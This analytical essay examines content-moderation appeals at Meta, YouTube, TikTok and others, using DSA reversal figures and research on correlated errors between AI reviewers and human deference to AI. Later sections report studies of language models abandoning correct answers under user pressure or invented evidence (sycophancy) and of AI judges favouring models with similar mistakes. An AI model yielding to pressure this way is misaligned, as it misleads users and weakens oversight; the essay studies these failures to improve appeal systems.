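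Some bans are hard to review from the posts alone. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. A reviewer who looked only at the posts might well have upheld the ban, because the evidence in her favour would have been in changes of password or login location. Meta says its new AI can already combine such signs to spot a stolen account, so Meta could presumably use them in appeals too. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

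Meta has previously restored two users' Facebook or Instagram accounts after a Bay Area television station asked about them, according to ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored*. Meta said its teams had found that the removals were errors, but would not explain how they had happened. Reporters choose cases that look unjust, so these stories are weak evidence of how often Meta gets bans wrong, but they do show that its ordinary appeals missed mistakes its staff could recognise when prompted to look.

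Human review does not always catch mistakes either. In a case the BBC reported in 2025, a human moderator apparently reviewed and upheld one man's Instagram ban in June. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and told him he had done nothing wrong, according to Slashdot's summary. Instagram banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him.

### Chatbots and closed accounts in autumn 2026

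Jasmine Ault, the Toronto woman whose appeal Meta closed within minutes, had stayed up for about 26 hours trying to contest the decision, according to SmarterArticles. In The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), she said she could reach only AI chatbots, which could not resolve the problem. When the news agency asked Meta about her case, the company pointed to a blog post about its support tools, including the AI support assistant it had launched in March.

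Users in Germany had similar trouble. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes how Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost two Instagram accounts in May because Meta had blocked the Facebook account linked to them. Meta's email gave no specific reason. He followed the email's link to appeal and saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any.

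His experience fits a preliminary European Commission finding, reported by the law firm Slaughter and May, that Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta evidently doesn't offer everyone its options for explaining hate speech appeals.

PRAZZLE Arts, a Hamburg-based platform for artists, also appealed without success, and Meta permanently disabled its Instagram page after a few months. PRAZZLE's founder, Ann Austin, subscribed to Meta Verified on Instagram and Facebook to reach a person. She reached one once, but that person could not help. Human support is of little use to someone wrongly banned unless the support agent can reopen the case or pass it to someone who can.

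After the March announcement, Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether it guarantees human oversight when it reviews an appeal, and how an appeal can work if the system that may have made the mistake reviews the case again. Meta answered neither question but said it gives users the reasons the Digital Services Act requires. A company whose staff decide every account appeal could easily have answered the first question.

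Meta's support assistant does a different job from the systems that decide appeals. Meta says the assistant typically responds in under five seconds, explains why a post was removed, shows the user's appeal options and tracks what happens next. It can also reset passwords and change settings. Meta reports that most users who gave feedback had a positive experience, but users who need a new password are much easier to satisfy than those who have permanently lost an account.

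Giving the assistant more power to fix problems also creates a security risk. Constantin reports that hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026. If a chatbot can restore access for an account's rightful owner, an impostor can also use it to gain access. Limiting the chatbot to explaining the process is safer, but it leaves people like Ault stuck.

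### YouTube's "manually reviewed" appeals

In late 2025, many creators said YouTube had terminated their channels by mistake and then rejected their appeals within minutes. Nani Josh, an animator with 650,000 subscribers, lost his channel in mid-November for alleged spam. He said YouTube rejected his appeal in five minutes, according to Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted*.

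YouTube's support team had told another creator on November 8 that "appeals are manually reviewed so it can take time to get a response". That creator had been waiting since October 1, according to PPC Land. Around the same time, YouTube admitted that it uses AI to help process creators' appeals, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported.

These statements are compatible if software sorts the appeals or suggests an answer and a person then decides. But the reported waiting times make it hard to believe that every appeal gets the same treatment. If one creator waits more than five weeks and another gets an answer in five minutes, something is sorting their appeals into different queues. A person could reject an obvious spam channel in five minutes, but only by starting on the appeal almost as soon as it arrived. Some creators received provisional notices that YouTube would reinstate their channels, then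 lost them again within hours.

YouTube removed technology tutorials as "dangerous" or "harmful" after allowing similar ones for years, and the affected creators could find no way to get a human review. Belanger (2025) reports in *YouTube denies AI was involved with odd removals of tech tutorials* that the company denied automation had caused the removals. Creators can't check the denial from outside, because bad instructions to human reviewers can lead to the same removals as a faulty classifier.

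YouTube responded to the complaints about terminations by manually reviewing hundreds of the cases circulating online. It said it upheld most of the terminations and overturned only a few, and it described many of the channels as mass uploaders of low-effort, scraped or deceptive videos. This is reasonable evidence that many of the complaints were unfounded, but weaker evidence about the appeals process, because YouTube reviewed these cases after they had attracted attention.

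YouTube also said that it upholds the "vast majority" of terminations on appeal and acknowledged "a handful" of mistakes, Search Engine Journal reported. Few reversals could result from accurate terminations or from an appeals process that seldom catches errors. Creator Handbook noted that YouTube gave no figure for overturned terminations in a year when it reported 12 million terminations.

A creator whose channel YouTube has terminated has up to a year to appeal and can give reasons, according to YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*. Each channel gets one appeal, and further attempts trigger the same template email. This limit stops people from flooding the queue, but it is much easier to defend if the one appeal gets a proper review. Since October 2025, YouTube has let some creators apply to start a new channel a year after termination, though without their old videos or subscribers.

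### TikTok and the accuracy of automated removals

TikTok reported that its automated systems acted without human review on 93.8% of violating content in the EU in the second half of 2025. It also said 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today.

In its first EU report, TikTok (2023) said that the relevant measure of its automated moderation was the outcome of appeals against automated removals. If TikTok still uses this measure, an automated removal may count as correct unless the user appeals and wins.

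On that reading, 2.4% of automated decisions were overturned on appeal. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of all complaints in the same period. If that rate applied to automated removals, about 5.2% of them led to an appeal (46.2% of 5.2% is 2.4%), and the two figures would be consistent. But the 97.6% accuracy figure would be too high, because wrongly removed videos whose owners did not appeal would count as correct decisions. Like Meta's checks on its own tools, the figure would also depend on how well the company reviews appeals.

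HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, suspects that TikTok automates more than it discloses. It found highly standardised processing times on TikTok and X, and took this as a sign that both platforms were automating decisions on a large scale without labelling them as automated. Staff working to a fixed deadline could also produce regular times. The finding is also about moderation decisions in general, not appeals specifically. Even so, TikTok could easily address the suspicion by stating in each notice whether a person or an automated system made the decision.

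### Reversal rates by platform

Platforms reported reversal rates ranging from under 10% to over 90% for the second half of 2025, according to figures Maynard compiled. Facebook and Instagram have one combined figure.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
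| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | about 36% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

Marketplaces probably reverse so many decisions because they remove listings on suspicion and put them back when the seller supplies more information. Google says it may reverse a decision because of new information or a further review. Its figures do not separate the two, so we can't tell from a 90% reversal rate how many of the initial decisions were careless.

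YouTube's reversal rate was very different six months earlier. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube received 489,532 complaints in the first half of 2025. It reversed 247,357 decisions and upheld 193,764, so it reversed 56% of the decisions that it either reversed or upheld. Most of the reversals lifted restrictions on payments to creators, who can easily appeal them.

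By the second half of the year, the number of complaints had risen fourteenfold. Successful complaints rose to about 670,000, while those that failed or ended without a decision rose from about 230,000 to 6.3 million. Even with complaints about YouTube advertising, which Google listed separately, the earlier total was only 2.2 million. YouTube probably changed what it counts as a complaint, perhaps because of the EU's new common template. It is unlikely to have become so much stricter in six months. Comparing only the two percentages would therefore be very misleading.

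A platform's average reversal rate also hides large differences between penalties. Google put appeals about closed Google accounts in a separate category, along with a small number of complaints about advertising. It reversed 7% of the decisions in that category in the first half of 2025, compared with 73% on Google Shopping. Many closed accounts surely belong to spammers, but users whose appeals are wrongly rejected lose the most when the penalty is a closed account.

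### Suspensions for unfounded complaints

YouTube also reported 1,516,915 suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the second half of 2025, out of about 1.65 million across all the very large platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, this kind of suspension stops the platform from processing a person's complaints for a time, but does not close their account. The Act reserves it for people who frequently file complaints with no merit, and requires a warning first.

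The number of suspensions is large relative to YouTube's 7.0 million complaints, which may help explain the low reversal rate. If each suspension followed three failed complaints, those complaints would account for 4.6 million of the total, and YouTube would have reversed about 27% of the rest. With two failed complaints per suspension, the figure would be 17%. The real pattern is unknown, but in either case a user with an ordinary complaint would have had better odds than the overall rate of 9.6% suggests.

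It is less clear who these people are. Many probably run spam operations that appeal automatically. But someone who gets a template rejection after five minutes, doubts that anyone read the appeal and tries again may look much the same to the software. If YouTube counts these repeat appeals as unfounded, it could be suspending people because its first answer didn't convince them. YouTube could help rule this out by publishing how many suspended users later turned out to have been right.

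### What the reports leave out

These rates don't show whether people or software decided the appeals. Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 100 decisions. On the first, people read every appeal, and only 100 deserve to succeed. On the second, 400 deserve to succeed, but software rejects 750, and people find 100 that deserve to succeed among the 250 they read. Both platforms report a rate of 10%, although the second wrongly rejected 300 appeals.

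A high rate is just as ambiguous. The platform may have careful reviewers, or its software may have restored thousands of posts at once after someone corrected a faulty entry in a matching bank. Google's median time to handle a complaint was under a day on every service it listed except Maps, but software, a large staff or both could explain that speed.

Google reports that in the first half of 2025 it processed 221,631 of YouTube's 741,820 notices of illegal content with no human involvement. For complaints, it publishes the number received, the reasons, the outcomes and the median time, but not how many it handled without a person. Since Google can count automated decisions on notices, it could presumably count them on appeals as well.

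The Act requires very large platforms to hire independent auditors every year, and these auditors can look inside the platforms' systems. According to KPMG, the obligations that drew the most negative opinions in the 2024–25 audits included complaint handling and the rules on misuse, which cover suspensions for unfounded complaints. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists no recommendation on complaint handling, which suggests that its auditor found nothing there to fix. That audit covered the year to May 2025, before YouTube's creators began reporting five-minute rejections.

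## When a second machine review corrects the first

A second review helps a user only if it gets right what the first review got wrong. That depends on how accurate the second reviewer is and on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Two models that are each right 95% of the time could correct nearly all of each other's errors or none of them.

### The share of errors that survives

Suppose each review is wrong in a share e of cases, and their errors have a correlation r. If r is 0, a mistake in one review makes a mistake in the other no more likely. If r is 1, both are wrong about exactly the same cases. The share of first-round errors that survives the second review is:

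e + r(1 − e)

The first term, e, is the share of the first review's errors that an independent second review would also miss. The second term, r(1 − e), is the extra share missed because the two reviews' mistakes are correlated. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which implies that both reviews are wrong in e² + re(1 − e) of all cases. Dividing by e gives the share among cases that the first review got wrong.

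| Second review | r | Errors that survive if e = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer with unrelated errors | 0 | 5% |
| A reviewer with similar errors | 0.6 | 62% |
| The same score, reused | 1 | 100% |

The formula assumes that both reviewers have the same error rate. Fewer errors can survive if the second reviewer is more accurate. A reviewer that is wrong in 2% of cases can repeat at most two-fifths of the mistakes of one that is wrong in 5%, however similar the two are. A less accurate reviewer can be useless even if its correlation with the first is low. For example, a coin toss is uncorrelated with the first review and corrects half of its errors, but it also reverses half of its correct decisions.

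The formula also doesn't distinguish between mistakenly removing harmless posts and mistakenly leaving up harmful ones. Only the first mistake matters to someone whose post was removed, so a platform should measure e and r on posts that broke no rule.

### What happens to 1,000 appeals

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 appeals, 300 are against wrong decisions. A re-review with r = 0.6 catches 38% of these errors, so it restores 114 people and leaves 186 wrongly rejected. If it also wrongly reverses 5% of the 700 correct decisions, it reinstates 35 violations. The formula's assumptions would imply only 2%, but the example uses 5% because appealed cases are harder than average.

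| Second review | People restored | People wrongly rejected | Violations reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score, reused | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Similar errors (r = 0.6) | 114 | 186 | 35 |
| Unrelated errors (r = 0) | 285 | 15 | 35 |

The reviewer with similar errors decides 779 of the 1,000 appeals correctly, only 79 more than the 700 it would get right by rejecting every appeal unread.

An outsider would see only the 149 reversals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta staff, treats successful appeals, excluding any that the platform granted by mistake, as a lower bound on wrongful removals. In this example the bound is 114, and the true number among appellants alone is 300. The paper notes that both reviews share the platform's policy, training and tooling, and that shared blind spots may suppress valid reversals.

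### Why appealed cases are harder

A platform's audits may show that its model classifies 95% of all content correctly. But most content is easy to classify, and the model's mistakes tend to be on the difficult content.

Suppose one post in ten is hard. A model gets 99% of the easy posts right but only 59% of the hard ones, which makes it 95% accurate overall. Hard posts then account for 82% of its mistakes. Suppose a second model has the same strengths and weaknesses, but its errors are otherwise unrelated to the first model's. If it reviews the first model's mistakes, it will get about 34% of them wrong, compared with 5% of all posts. The difficulty of the posts alone produces a correlation of 0.3 between the two models' errors, even if the models share no training data and don't misunderstand the same rule.

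Users then choose which decisions to appeal, which tends to make mistakes more common among appeals than among removals. Agarwal and colleagues note that people are more likely to appeal an obviously wrong removal, and that a reviewer is also more likely to recognise it. The mistakes that users appeal may therefore be easier to fix than those they let go. But appeals as a whole are harder to judge than ordinary content, and a platform can only learn how accurate its re-review is by testing it on appeals.

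Several models can agree on a decision and still be wrong. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) tested a system for moderating Korean hate speech in which cases were decided without a person whenever three language models agreed. The models agreed on 143 cases and were wrong about 31 (22%). Their accuracy depended on how much Korean annotators had agreed about the same material.

### Mistakes above the cutoff

When a platform automatically rejects appeals of decisions on posts that scored above a cutoff, the classifier's most confident mistakes never reach the second review. If 120 of the 300 wrong decisions involved posts above the cutoff, a flawless second review could correct only the other 180, and one that catches 38% of the errors it reviews would correct about 68.

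A cutoff can do harm because a model can be confident about decisions that people dispute. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compared a language model's scores with people's ratings on 142,658 comments. Where the model gave a 0.97 probability that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of the human raters agreed. A system with a cutoff of 0.95 would have treated those comments as settled.

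Platforms can rescale such scores to make them more realistic. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested one standard method on several language models and found that it changed no model's verdict on any item. A cutoff depends on the scores ranking the mistakes below the correct decisions. If they don't, a higher cutoff leaves fewer people without a review, but those people may be just as likely to be innocent. A platform can check this by having people review a random sample of appeals from above the cutoff.

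### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third by chance. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies had built them.

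This 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It isn't the r in the formula, which depends on how often both are wrong together. When an appeal has only two possible outcomes, as it usually does, two wrong reviewers always agree.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). An automated appeal reviewer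 is in much the same position as these judges, because it has to assess an earlier answer without being given the correct one. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Two experiments from 2026 measured r directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained little of this.

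In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two chatbot answers. On a general test, these three were right 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a safety test, which is somewhat closer to moderation, they were right 71% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.60.

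The last column below shows what the formula gives for these results if one model in each group had made the initial decision and another had reviewed it.

| Models and task | Error rate | r | Errors that would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok, general test (Hossain and colleagues) | 8% | 0.56 | 60% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, safety test (Hossain and colleagues) | 29% | 0.60 | 72% |
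| Three Gemini models, general test (Hossain and colleagues) | 13% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Five small open-weight models, general test (Hossain and colleagues) | 34% | 0.20 | 47% |
| Nine models, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 32% | 0.39 | 59% |

So 0.6 is a realistic value for capable models from different companies, though it may be pessimistic. None of these tasks involved applying a platform's rules to a user's post, and none introduced new information, as an appeal can.

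Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, used tasks more like appeals, asking 28 models to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Models from different families again had an average correlation of about 0.6, but this is a different statistic, which describes hidden scores that the researchers assume lie behind each yes-or-no vote. With a 5% error rate, a hidden correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.27, and about 31% of errors would survive the second review. Li and Hai also found that the correlation can differ between cases that deserve approval and cases that don't. A platform that measured only how consistently its models recognise real violations could therefore miss the correlation that matters to people whose harmless posts it removed.

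Studies of moderation suggest which mistakes the models share. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. Across the services, words such as "gay", "jews" and "disabled" contributed to harmless sentences being classed as hate speech. The services also tended to flag people arguing against hate speech or using a slur their own community had reclaimed. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) studied reclaimed slurs and found low agreement between the models and human annotators. Both general-purpose models and models built for moderation did worst on the n-word, and neither type was consistently better. Someone who loses a post over a reclaimed slur may therefore gain little if a different kind of model handles the appeal.

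### What can make the second review more independent

A second review can correct the first by gathering new evidence. The best example is Amazon's seller appeals, where a second reviewer re-examines appeals that a first reviewer has rejected. Du, Li and Huang (2026) observed in *Reviewing the Reviewer* that second reviewers often reversed a rejection because they had made further checks, such as consulting a supplier database or validating an invoice, rather than because they had reasoned better about the same file. Cases that ended in a reversal involved 144% more checks on average than the others.

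They then built a system to predict the second reviewer's decision. A language model working from the file alone matched the human decision in 70.8% of cases. When the model could also reply that it needed a particular document, the figure rose to 87.5%. Adding a structured record of how reviewers had resolved earlier cases brought it to 95.8%. In live use, the system matched the human reviewer in 132 of 136 cases and never approved a seller whom the reviewer had rejected.

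The offline test was small, probably about 25 cases. The study covered a little over 260, 136 of them live, and held back a fifth of the rest for testing. The last step, from 87.5% to 95.8%, may therefore represent only two appeals. The scoring also counted a request for more information as correct when the reviewer had relied on checks that the system couldn't make. This is sensible, but a seller who receives such a request still doesn't have an answer.

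Evidence of this kind is easier to find in commerce than in speech, because an invoice is either genuine or not, while no database can confirm that a post was a joke. Account appeals fall in between, since login records can show that a stranger took over an account. An appeal system that uses such records also meets the Oversight Board's objection to rerunning the same process on the same inputs.

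Using a different supplier's model for the second review may not help much. In Kohli's experiment, models from the same family made only slightly more similar errors than models from different families, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's own.

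The measured overlap in errors was much lower, at 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight ones, but the small models were wrong about 34% of the time, compared with 11% for the leading models. If a small model reviewed a leading model's decisions, it would catch roughly 57% of the errors but wrongly reverse about a third of the correct decisions. In the example of 1,000 appeals, that would restore about 170 people and reinstate about 230 violations. A weak model that makes different errors is better suited to flagging doubtful cases than to deciding them.

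Adding more models has a similar limit. Nine reviewers whose errors have a correlation of r provide as much information as 9/(1 + 8r) independent reviewers, which is 2.2 for Kohli's nine models. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

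A model trained on different examples should make different mistakes, but further training doesn't guarantee this. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training in judging answers, and the correlation between their errors only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Examples from the service being moderated can still improve accuracy. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, a simple statistical model trained on labelled comments from the same service ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the language model, which had seen no such examples.

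For appeals, the source of the second model's training labels matters most. If a platform trains that model on the first model's decisions, or on those of moderators who misread the same rule, the second model will learn the same mistakes. Properly investigated past appeals and decisions by outside bodies would make better training data, although there are far fewer of them.

A re-review needs a question that makes the model examine something else, because rewording the original question is not enough. When Kohli rephrased the instructions or reversed the order of the possible answers, the correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. If the first review asked whether a post contains graphic violence, the second could ask whether any exception to the rule applies, and what in the post or the appeal supports it. The Oversight Board suggested exploring tags that let users point to a possible exception,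 such as news reporting or satire.

Having models argue opposite sides, a design Kath and colleagues describe in their survey, also changes the question. But debate can spread mistakes as well as correct them. *SLMJury* (2026) found that one form of debate made small models worse at deciding whether an answer was right, because a model that had been correct could switch to another model's confident but wrong verdict. Debate has sometimes helped in open-ended tasks, where there is more to discuss than a yes or no.

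**More computation.** Running the same model again achieves very little. Li and Hai ran each model three times with some randomness in its answers, and the typical hidden correlation between runs was 1.00. In Kohli's test, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the accuracy of the vote from 72% to 69%. Many of those models were not built to reason at length, so newer ones may benefit more. Extra computation seems most useful when the model has new material to work with, which an appeal can provide.

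### When the model gives in

Appeals are pointless if the model never changes its answer, but anyone can win if it changes its answer too easily. Researchers call a language model's tendency to go along with the user "sycophancy". They usually measure it by asking the model a question, objecting to the answer, and counting how often the model changes it.

That count mixes good changes with bad ones. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated them by replaying about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven leading models. Each replay contained a question, an answer the model was committed to and a scripted objection from the user. They compared it with an exchange that was identical except for the objection, so they could attribute the difference to it. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers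 without showing any work. A count of changed answers would make these two models look alike.

Models were several times more likely to change an answer they had been unsure of. But among the most affected models, about half of the changed answers were ones the model had been certain of, so a platform can't assume that a confident reviewer will resist pressure.

The models that gave way most when a user asserted the opposite answer were not generally those that gave way most when a user only expressed doubt. Pressure also pushed models towards "no" when the researchers asked yes-or-no questions. If the same thing happens in appeals, the wording of the question could affect who wins. A model would lean towards the user if asked whether the post breaks the rules, and towards the platform if asked whether the removal was a mistake. A platform could test for this by asking both questions about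 the same cases.

Users can also sway a model by persisting. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only questions that the model had answered correctly twice, the second time with the options swapped. In all three models tested, users changed more of these answers by repeating a wrong opinion over several rounds, or by describing the wrong answer, than by stating the opinion once. If a chatbot lets people keep arguing about a ban, those who argue longest might therefore be more likely to get it overturned.

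Letting the model reason at length before it answers seems to help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that whether a challenged model gives in or corrects itself depends on how much it can write first. With enough space to reason, even an objection that contained no information could prompt a useful second look. A re-review that returns only "upheld" or "reversed" may save money where a longer answer would help most.

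Unlike a bare objection, an appeal can include false evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested this problem with generated objections that contained invented authors, citations and abstracts. Some argued for a wrong answer after a model had answered correctly, and others argued for the right answer after a model had answered incorrectly. Platforms could test their appeal systems in the same way, using past cases whose correct outcome they know, and report separately how often the system reverses wrong decisions and how often it reverses correct ones. A system that reverses many wrong decisions and few correct ones is responding to the merits of the appeals, while similar rates for both indicate that it is responding to users' pleading regardless of merit.

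### Who gains from well-written appeals

Suppose good writing raises an appeal's chance of success by 20 percentage points, whether or not the appeal deserves to succeed. If all 1,000 people in the earlier example submit well-written appeals, the re-review restores 60 more people whose posts were harmless. It also reinstates 140 more violations, because 700 of the original decisions were correct and only 300 were wrong. The totals rise to 174 people restored and 175 violations reinstated. The platform would probably respond by making the model stricter, which would leave anyone who wrote a plain appeal with a worse chance than before.

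Fluent and confident writers have an advantage in any system that relies on written argument, including those run by people. AI writing tools could reduce this advantage by helping someone with a good case but poor English explain it as clearly as a lawyer would, and by helping users who don't know which facts matter choose them. That benefit is a reason not to reject appeals merely because they look machine-written.

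The same tools help people who appeal in bulk. A spam operation can generate thousands of different, polite and detailed appeals, learn which ones succeed and adjust the rest, while an ordinary user may appeal once in ten years and has no chance to practise. People who don't appeal gain nothing from a more generous system. Agarwal and colleagues note that groups who appeal less get less protection from any check that relies on appeals.

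A platform can reduce the influence of writing style by having one model turn each appeal into a short list of factual claims and another decide the case from that list and the post. The list will lose some meaning, especially when tone matters, as with satire, so the second model should be able to consult the original appeal. The platform can also test for the influence of style by rewriting old appeals in plainer or more polished language, keeping the facts the same, and checking whether the decisions change. When it can check a claim in its own records, it doesn't need to rely on how well the user explains it.

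## What human reviewers add and where to use them

A human reviewer is the usual alternative to a second machine review. People can phone a supplier, recognise a local joke or see that a rule was never meant to cover a particular case. They also get tired, work to quotas and tend to agree with software that has already given an answer. Whether they improve an appeal depends on their task and on how much time, information and authority the platform gives them.

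### The jobs a person can do

*Humans in the Loop*, by the law scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine reasons why lawmakers might add a person to an automated system. The table applies them to appeals.

| Role | In an appeal, the person would | Does an appeal need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Overturn a wrong decision | Yes |
| Justificatory | Explain the decision | Yes |
| Interface | Help the user through the process | Yes, for users who get stuck |
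| Dignitary | Treat the user as a person and hear them out | Mainly when the stakes are high |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Yes, but only with real control over it |
| Resilience | Stop a system that has gone wrong | Yes, though engineers can do this |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Before irreversible steps, such as deleting an account's data |
| Stand-in | Show that the company has done something | No |
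| "Warm body" | Keep a job | No |

The most important thing human reviewers do is correct the machine's mistakes. The machine may have got a fact wrong, applied a sound rule to a case the rule doesn't fit, or reproduced a bias. The Al-Shifa video needed the second kind of correction, because someone had to recognize that the user was raising awareness.

Each job also needs different powers, as Crootof and colleagues point out. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision needs to know how the machine reached it, but doesn't need to be able to change it. Someone whose job is to take the blame needs no power at all. A platform can therefore truthfully say that a person was involved even if that person could do nothing for the user. The support agent PRAZZLE's founder reached through Meta Verified seems to have been in that position.

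Even reviewers who can change the result may leave many errors uncorrected. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were still wrong, which is far too high for a process that includes human review. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap.

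### Do people notice the machine's mistakes?

The clearest way to measure deference is to show the machine's answer to some people, withhold it from others, and compare their decisions on the cases the machine got wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested this on decisions about teaching. Tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time when they saw the AI's wrong label and 52% of the time when they saw no label. For lay participants, the figures were 76% and 54%. Expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it. Showing the AI's written reasoning made people more likely to follow its mistakes, while highlighting passages in the text had no notable effect.

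How well reviewers catch mistakes also depends on the type of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the spelling mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules of the task. The 31% apparently comes from one hard table, and every participant saw suggestions, so the low rate may reflect the table's difficulty as well as deference to the AI. It is still worrying for appeals, where the dispute is usually about how a rule applies.

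The researchers also made half the participants enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy barely changed. A moderation tool that requires a written reason for reversing a decision, but only a click for upholding it, would probably have a similar effect. Platforms can avoid this by requiring the same amount of work either way. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People with a low opinion of AI and automation caught more errors.

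People can also trust machines too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing the AI's advice. Members of the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. An appeals reviewer with that habit would overturn some good decisions, but would at least be thinking independently.

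Independent review has limits because cases that are hard for a machine can also be hard for people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. On the 76 that the AI got wrong, people working without its help were right only 19.3% of the time. The problem of correlated errors therefore applies to human reviewers too, even when they never see the machine's answer. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong.

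### Conditions that make review work

The simplest condition to change is when reviewers see the AI's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes earlier research which found that making people decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance, but people prefer and trust systems that don't require this. A platform that lets its reviewers choose their own tools may therefore end up with the design that leads to more over-reliance.

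Another option is to show reviewers the AI's evidence but hide its verdict. In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), some people saw only the evidence and search results that an AI had gathered. When the AI's hidden verdict was correct, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, seeing the evidence did not make them less accurate, but other forms of help did.

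In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a third design on a task close to moderation. They built a mock social media site and asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. Each participant who had help saw two illegal posts, and the researchers made the AI wrong about one of them.

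| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

If the difference in the first row is real, which the study couldn't establish, the single suggestion gives better results only when the AI is wrong less than about one time in seven. Initial decisions that users appeal are probably wrong more often than that, since platforms in the EU reverse roughly a third of them. Arguments on both sides would then be worth the extra half-minute. But participants' written explanations were no better than those of people without help, and when the AI suggested an overly broad law, most people in both groups still chose a severe penalty.

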